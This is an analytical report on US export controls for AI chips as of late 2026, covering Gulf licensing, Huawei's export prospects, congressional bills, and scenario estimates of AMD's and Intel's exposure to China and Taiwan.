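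Nvidia chips that Chinese tenants can no longer use are becoming available to other customers, which works against AMD. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s came up for resale within a week, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and that Asian operators began courting American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Large buyers turned to AMD mainly because Nvidia's chips were scarce, so freeing Nvidia chips for Western customers slightly reduces demand for AMD's. The effect should be small compared with Nvidia's total sales, and it may be temporary.

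Some sellers are stricter than the law requires. Stan cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's chips now refuse to supply any cloud provider that will rent even part of the capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's GPUs, and BIS permits up to 12 million TPP.

Data-centre owners in the United States may gain too. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad, because no chip leaves the country. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Nanos and colleagues expect more such legislation.

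Suppliers outside US reach gain least from the rule, at least for now, because the only ones are the Chinese makers.

### Second suppliers in the Gulf

The Gulf is where Nvidia's rivals have won their most visible orders outside the United States. Two state-backed companies account for most of them: G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The announced plans are these, with Nvidia's for comparison:

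| Vendor | Buyer | Announced | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | G42 | July 2023 | Nine supercomputers, the first three in the US |
| AMD | Humain | May 2025 | 500 megawatts over five years |
| Nvidia | Humain | May 2025 | Up to 500 megawatts over five years |
| Qualcomm | Humain | October 2025 | 200 megawatts from 2026 |
| AMD, with Cisco | Joint venture with Humain | November 2025 | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts |

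AMD and Humain put the cost of their first plan at up to $10 billion. The joint venture with Cisco, a network equipment maker, may overlap with that plan and is due to begin with AMD's MI450. Qualcomm, a Californian company best known for phone processors, is new to data-centre accelerators. Its AI200 uses the kind of memory found in phones, so Qualcomm does not have to compete with AMD and Nvidia for HBM. Qualcomm had no record in this market, so being able to cite Humain as a customer was worth as much to it as the revenue from the order.

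All of these vendors need a licence to install controlled chips in the Gulf. The Commerce Department granted the first large licences to the local companies G42 and Humain in November 2025. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. Humain's plans with Nvidia and Qualcomm and its joint venture with AMD add up to 1.7 gigawatts, so its first approval covered roughly 4% of that capacity.

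If "equivalent" means that the government limits Humain by computing power, an order for AMD's chips uses up the same allowance as an order for Nvidia's. Humain then cannot get more computing power by adding a second supplier, but it can still get better prices or earlier delivery.

Cerebras did much of its business with G42 without exporting anything. It built the first of the joint supercomputers in California and Texas, where they needed no export licence, and G42 could use them from Abu Dhabi. The arrangement left Cerebras heavily dependent on G42, which provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to the prospectus Cerebras filed in 2024. A US government review of G42's investment then held up Cerebras's stock market listing until officials cleared the investment in March 2025. Cerebras has since signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion,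 which should make it much less vulnerable to a change in policy towards the Gulf.

American operators also need licences in the region. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had permission to ship chips equivalent in computing power to 60,400 more A100s to the Emirates. That is a total processing performance (TPP) of about 300 million, or 19,000 H200s. The US government still prefers American operators there too. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement of May 2025 would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

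### Whether restrictions hand these markets to Huawei

Critics of nearly every attempt to restrict sales to third countries have objected that the buyers will turn to China. When the Biden administration proposed the Diffusion Rule, Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, wrote that it would shrink the world market for American chips by 80% and give it to the Chinese. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the same argument. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the Gulf agreements by arguing that Huawei would supply whatever the United States refused to sell. There is a precedent in telecoms equipment. Huawei won much of the developing world's market with low prices and Chinese state finance, and many countries later found its networks expensive to remove.

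Critics such as McGuire answer that Huawei has very few chips to sell abroad, because it cannot make enough even for Chinese buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected most or all of Huawei's chips that year to go to customers in China.

The known attempts to export Ascend chips support the critics. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of them by the end of 2026 in a national AI project. Sacks cited the announcement as proof that his warnings had come true. Within a day her office withdrew the statement, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering low thousands of its older 910B chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a sale. In November the head of Huawei's Korean business announced plans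 to sell Ascend systems in South Korea in 2026. Huawei publishes no export figures, and none of these cases is a confirmed delivery.

The quantities are also tiny compared with the American orders. By TPP, 3,000 Ascend 910Bs would equal about 1,200 H200s, and 3,000 of the larger 910Cs would equal about 2,400. If Huawei had exported a tenth of the 572,000 chips that IDC counted for the first half of 2026, those exports would have equalled 22,000 to 45,000 H200s. That is less than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-group country, and exporting them would have left Chinese companies even shorter of chips.

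The lack of exports is due partly to supply, but Washington has also discouraged buyers. BIS warned about Huawei's Ascend chips on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule. It first said in its press release that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke US rules, but soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance, so a company with business in both countries could get into trouble for buying the chips or for refusing them because of the guidance.

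Washington has also used access to American chips as leverage. G42 had worked closely with Huawei, but in 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. G42 gave up Huawei because it expected American chips in return, which supports Sacks's view that the United States has to offer something. But the case also shows that a licence requirement with conditions can push Huawei out of a market without unrestricted sales.

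Small orders may be Huawei's best opportunity. It could supply a government that wants 2,000 chips for its ministries, but not a gigawatt campus. The Diffusion Rule gave Huawei little advantage with small orders, because it exempted those of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS withdrew several of the old licence exceptions in November 2026, and the firm names only the one for manufacturers as surviving. A Thai university that wants 200 of the most powerful chips now seems to need a licence. If officials process such applications slowly, the new rule, which has no quotas, could still help Huawei more than the old one would have.

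Huawei can also serve foreign customers without shipping them anything. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering some of them remote access to its CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, in data centres in China. Export figures would not include this business. But it would use chips that Chinese companies want, and few governments would choose to keep sensitive data in China.

The remote-access rule probably makes large Ascend exports less likely in the near term. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and keep inference abroad. They would then need more accelerators at home, and Beijing has been keeping most of the licensed H200s out. How many more they would need depends on how much smuggled hardware is already there. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have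 reached China despite the restrictions. At 2 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 chips, nearly as many as all the Ascends IDC counted in 2025.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence that Nvidia chips still reach China from trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The average price is stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues consider possible only if many contain AI chips. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If they are right, Nvidia was still Huawei's main competitor in China after the bans, and stricter enforcement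 in Southeast Asia will help Huawei most in its home market.

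## What vendors gain or lose if US-China relations ease or worsen

Presidents Trump and Xi reached no new agreement on chips, tariffs or rare earths when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the US published its remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Chipmakers therefore have to plan for 2027 without knowing whether the Chinese market will open further or close.

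### A truce until January

The US and Chinese presidents were meeting for the third time that year. Ng reported that at the first two meetings, in Beijing and Washington, they had agreed on a Board of Trade, a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, and an extension of their trade truce to 10 January 2027. They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Relations could therefore improve for months without changing what AMD may sell.

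The dispute over chips could also end the truce. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new American rule. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within Trump's administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president himself.

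Trump has acknowledged that diplomacy affects the timing of controls. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies ends on the same day as the truce, so if the truce breaks down in January, the rule could return at once.

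### Export controls in the defence bill

Congress may tighten the rules even if the presidents get on well. On 8 December negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three export-control acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

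Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures proposed for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, it overrode him.

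| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licences | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department track exported AI chips | In the defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | In the defence bill |
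| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate the renting of computing power | Passed by the House in January |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Not among the three acts named in reports on the defence bill |

The Blackwell ban would block few sales that AMD can make today, because chips of that class already face a presumption of denial. But it would stop the president from offering such chips to Beijing in a trade deal, probably until at least mid-2028. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January would also further delay each sale of older chips, because it gave Congress 30 days to block a licence.

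Chip tracking could hurt sales by increasing Chinese opposition to American chips. Beijing objected to the idea when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025. If tracking becomes law, Chinese officials will have a better argument against every American accelerator, including those that Washington licenses. The Match Act would help American vendors by making it harder for SMIC to expand production for Huawei, but only where both governments let them sell.

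The Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the previous year's defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December 2025. BIS adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 rule. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

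### How large the Chinese market is

What a vendor could gain from easier trade depends first on how much China spends on accelerators. Published estimates use different methods and years, so the table extends three of them to 2027:

| Starting point | Calculation | Market in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's count of chips shipped | 4 million chips a year at $9,200 each, Huawei's average revenue per chip | About $37 billion |
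| Frost & Sullivan's forecast | 142.5 billion yuan in 2024, growing steadily to 1,337 billion in 2029 | About $75 billion |
| Jensen Huang's estimate | $50 billion in 2025, growing by half each year | About $110 billion |

The first figure is probably too low. IDC counts what vendors shipped while both governments were holding back supply, and Nvidia's best chips cost far more than Huawei's. Moore Threads cited the forecast from Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, in its 2025 share prospectus, where predicting a large market helped to sell the shares. Huang was describing what Nvidia could sell if it were free to offer competitive products, which he was lobbying for.

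### Three cases for AMD

Estimating AMD's sales from market size requires assuming what share of the market China would leave open to American vendors and how much of that share AMD would win.

The low case assumes an open share of 10%. In July 2026 Beijing planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s. At $25,000 each, 200,000 would cost $5 billion, about an eighth of the smallest market estimate. The middle case assumes 30%, with private companies buying American chips for training and state-funded data centres using Chinese ones. The high case assumes 50%, which is less than the 59% of units that Nvidia and AMD together supplied in 2025.

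The middle case assumes that AMD takes 7% of the open share, the low case 4% and the high case 15%. The middle figure is in line with AMD's share of its combined shipments with Nvidia to China in 2025 and of the two companies' combined worldwide data-centre revenue, both about 7%.

Gross profit in the table is 30% of sales, which is AMD's company-wide margin of 55% minus the 25% duty. This assumes that the duty applies to the full price and that AMD cannot pass it on to customers. The comparison with AMD's total revenue uses an annual rate of $68 billion, four times its forecast for the last quarter of 2026.

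| For 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese market | $40 billion | $75 billion | $110 billion |
| Share open to US vendors | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| AMD's part of that share | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| AMD's sales | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Compared with AMD's total revenue | 0.2% | 2.3% | 12% |
| Gross profit | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

In the middle case, AMD would regain roughly the $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of sales that the MI308 ban reportedly cost it in 2025. That sum now matters much less to AMD, which expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on its November earnings call. Revenue would then be about $94 billion, and the middle case would add less than 2%.

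Sales in the high case are about 50 times those in the low case. The open share varies most between the two, by a factor of five, while AMD's part of that share varies by a factor of less than four and the estimates of market size by less than three. Beijing controls the open share, so more American licences alone would do little for AMD.

The high case also depends on a policy change in Washington. AMD would have to export about 330,000 accelerators at $25,000 each. The 50% cap would allow that only if AMD had shipped 660,000 of the same models to American users. AMD could reach such sales more easily with its newer MI350 series, but those chips compete with Blackwell and would presumably fall under the ban in the defence bill.

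### What would reduce the gain

Nvidia would return to China at the same time. In the middle case it would sell about $21 billion of accelerators there, some of which it already sells as graphics cards. That is 4.5% of its revenue at the current rate, about twice AMD's proportion. Easier trade would therefore help Nvidia more, unless Chinese buyers deliberately spread their orders across suppliers.

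Chinese customers may not want to depend on Nvidia or AMD. AMD said in its annual report that MI308 sales depend on customer demand, Chinese import rules and American licences, so all three must be favourable at once. It also warned that the controls make it easier for Chinese competitors to develop and sell their own products. A Chinese company that moved its software to Huawei's chips in 2025 has already paid for that switch, and AMD would have to persuade it to pay for another.

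If manufacturing capacity is limited, selling to China could reduce a vendor's profit. Suppose AMD sold $1.6 billion of accelerators to China by giving up the same amount of sales elsewhere. Its revenue would not change, but the duty would reduce its gross profit by about $0.4 billion. AMD would give up fewer sales elsewhere if the chips needed different factories. TSMC makes the MI325X on an older process than the MI450, so the two need not compete for wafers, but both need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

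A reversal would also leave AMD with unsaleable stock again. In 2025 AMD lost about eight and a half months of sales, at an annual rate of roughly $2.3 billion. The $800 million charge was about a third of that annual figure. A charge of the same proportion would be about $0.5 billion in the middle case and $2.8 billion in the high case. At a 30% margin, AMD would need about 14 months of uninterrupted sales to earn back the charge in either case.

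Past openings, such as those for the A800 and the H20, barely lasted that long. If AMD later recovered 45% of the charge, as it did in 2025, it would break even after about eight months. It could reduce the risk further by making chips only after it has the licence and the customer's money. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full and in advance.

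### AMD's and Intel's other sales in China

Most of AMD's and Intel's sales in China come from CPUs for PCs and servers and from other chips that are not AI accelerators. A wider trade conflict would put those sales at risk.

edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting*, a copy of a note in AMD's accounts, gives AMD's sales by the customer's billing address. Intel earned 24% of its revenue from billings to China in 2025, according to Intel's *Form 10-K*, and total revenue was $52.9 billion (Intel (2026) published the total with its results).

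| | AMD, 2023 | AMD, 2024 | AMD, 2025 | Intel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales billed to China | $3.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $7.8 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Share of total revenue | 15% | 24% | 22% | 24% |

AMD's sales in China, including Hong Kong, grew by $1.5 billion to $7.8 billion in 2025, even though it lost most of its MI308 business that year. IDC counted 160,000 AMD accelerators in China in 2025. Even at $10,000 each, they would account for only about a fifth of those sales.

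Counting sales by billing address overstates how much the two companies depend on Chinese users. Many of the world's laptops are assembled in China, so a processor that AMD bills to a manufacturer there may end up in a German office. AMD would keep that sale if Beijing banned American processors from Chinese government offices, but would lose it if Beijing stopped the chips at the border. Stopping them would also cost the Chinese factory the sale of the laptop.

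### How a dispute could spread

A complete American ban on China-specific accelerators would now cost AMD very little. It forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales for the first quarter of 2026, or $400 million at an annual rate. Its existing licences cover only "certain China-based customers", according to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026). AMD has already written off much of the stock it would be left with, since it reversed less than half of its 2025 inventory charge. It could still lose money on any chips it has made for China since taking that charge.

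China could retaliate by restricting American processors, which it has already begun to replace. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the Chinese government was using purchasing guidelines to phase Intel and AMD processors out of official PCs and servers. Such restrictions can lead a supplier to withdraw from part of the market. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, another American company, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying data centres in China.

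China is unlikely to suddenly ban all American processors because it could not replace them. The Chinese processor maker Hygon had sales of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while AMD and Intel together sold more than $20 billion of chips to China that year. To make more processors, Chinese designers would also need SMIC's scarce advanced manufacturing capacity, which Huawei wants for its Ascend chips. A ban on some uses is more plausible. If it cut AMD's and Intel's Chinese sales by a fifth, AMD would lose $1.6 billion in annual sales and Intel $2.5 billion.

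Intel may be the easier political target because of the US government's stake in it. Under an August 2025 agreement, Intel committed up to 433 million shares to the government, equal to nearly 9% of its shares outstanding in January 2026. Intel, which earns 70% of its revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries.

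Antitrust law gives Beijing a way to punish individual companies. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a network equipment maker. AMD is similarly vulnerable. When it bought the chip designer Xilinx in 2022, the regulator made it promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and American export controls can force it to break such a promise.

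China's antitrust law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year. When regulators fined Qualcomm $975 million in 2015, they based the fine on 8% of its sales in China. A fine of 10% of sales in China would be about $0.8 billion for AMD and $1.3 billion for Intel. Regulators can also block a merger by withholding approval. Intel dropped its purchase of the Israeli chip manufacturer Tower in 2023 because it had not received Chinese approval, and paid a $353 million termination fee.

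Chinese limits on mineral exports would hurt chipmakers through their suppliers. Factories use small amounts of rare earths, gallium and germanium in materials and equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules for rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips, then suspended them under the truce. Nobody outside the factories knows how long their stocks would last. If a shortage cut AMD's output by 5% for a year, the company would lose about $3.4 billion of sales, twice as much as it lost on the MI308. Nvidia would face the same shortage because both companies depend on TSMC.

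### Taiwan and the limits of a second supplier

A blockade of Taiwan or a war there would do far more damage. AMD gets all its wafers for processors and GPUs at 7 nanometres or below from TSMC. It has no long-term contracts with some of its manufacturers, and they don't have to supply any minimum quantity beyond existing orders. At the rate AMD forecast for the end of 2026, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue in a quarter without sales. Its sales would fall gradually, because it could finish and sell some chips already outside Taiwan.

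A second supplier would be little help to customers if production in Taiwan were disrupted, because AMD and its main rivals all depend on TSMC. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan.

Intel has more protection because it makes most of its own chips, many of them in the United States. But it told investors that some of its products come entirely from Taiwan and that many others need parts from there that it could not quickly replace. TSMC makes some Intel chips, including the Gaudi accelerators. Intel also has a leading factory in Israel, with no insurance for business lost there because of war.

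AMD also depends on a Chinese company, Tongfu Microelectronics. Two joint ventures with Tongfu affiliates, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, do most of AMD's assembly, testing and packaging. Washington could disrupt this work by blacklisting Tongfu, as could Beijing by restricting exports. Either move would directly affect mainly ordinary processors, because TSMC handles the most advanced packaging for AMD's accelerators.

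### Comparing the losses

These events differ greatly in size. The figures below are lost sales, except for the fine, and use the assumptions above:

| Event | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on remaining China-specific accelerators | Up to $0.4 billion a year | Close to zero |
| Maximum antitrust fine on Chinese sales | $0.8 billion, once | $1.3 billion, once |
| Chinese ban affecting a fifth of sales there | $1.6 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year |
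| Mineral shortage that cuts output by 5% | $3.4 billion a year | $2.6 billion a year |
| Loss of all sales in China | $7.8 billion a year | $12.7 billion a year |
| Three-month halt at TSMC | About $17 billion | Smaller, but not published |

Lost accelerator sales are therefore AMD's smallest risk in China. In an ordinary trade conflict, the main risk is to its other products, which Beijing can restrict gradually and has already started to replace. Intel faces the same risk but is in a worse position, because it sells more in China and its total revenue is not growing.

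This risk is shrinking relative to AMD's revenue. If its Chinese sales stayed at $7.8 billion, they would be 11% of revenue at the rate forecast for the end of 2026, half the share of a year earlier. Growth is coming from data centres, which brought in 64% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 47% a year before, Kovar reported. The buyers of data-centre chips are mostly American, so AMD is becoming less dependent on Chinese customers. It is also becoming more exposed to Taiwan, because TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

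The importance of the Taiwan risk depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If there were a 2% chance each year of a halt that cost AMD a full year's revenue, the average annual loss would be about $1.4 billion, close to what AMD would gain in sales if trade eased as in the middle case. At 0.5%, it would be about $0.3 billion. These averages are a poor guide because a company might not survive the year of the halt.

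### How chipmakers plan for it

AMD and Nvidia treat accelerator sales to China as extra revenue and have often left them out of their forecasts. AMD's revenue forecasts for the second and third quarters of 2026, published three months apart, contain no separate figure for the MI308.

Such forecasts protect a company's reputation with investors more than its business. AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, give or take 3%, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). That margin of $510 million is five times the last MI308 forecast, so a sudden ban on MI308 sales would not make AMD miss its target. AMD includes its other Chinese sales, worth $7.8 billion, in its ordinary forecast instead of forecasting them separately.

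More of AMD's risk comes from its orders to suppliers. Its unconditional purchase commitments rose from $12.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $30.3 billion six months later. AMD made them to secure scarce supplies for customers such as OpenAI and Meta, and it would still owe much of the money if a new rule or a Chinese ban reduced demand.

Reducing dependence on Taiwan takes years, and customers have to pay for it. Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost AMD 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. Intel wants to manufacture chips for other designers and is counting on their desire for factories outside Taiwan. But early in 2026 it warned that it might pause or abandon its next leading-edge manufacturing process, 14A, if it could not find a large outside customer.
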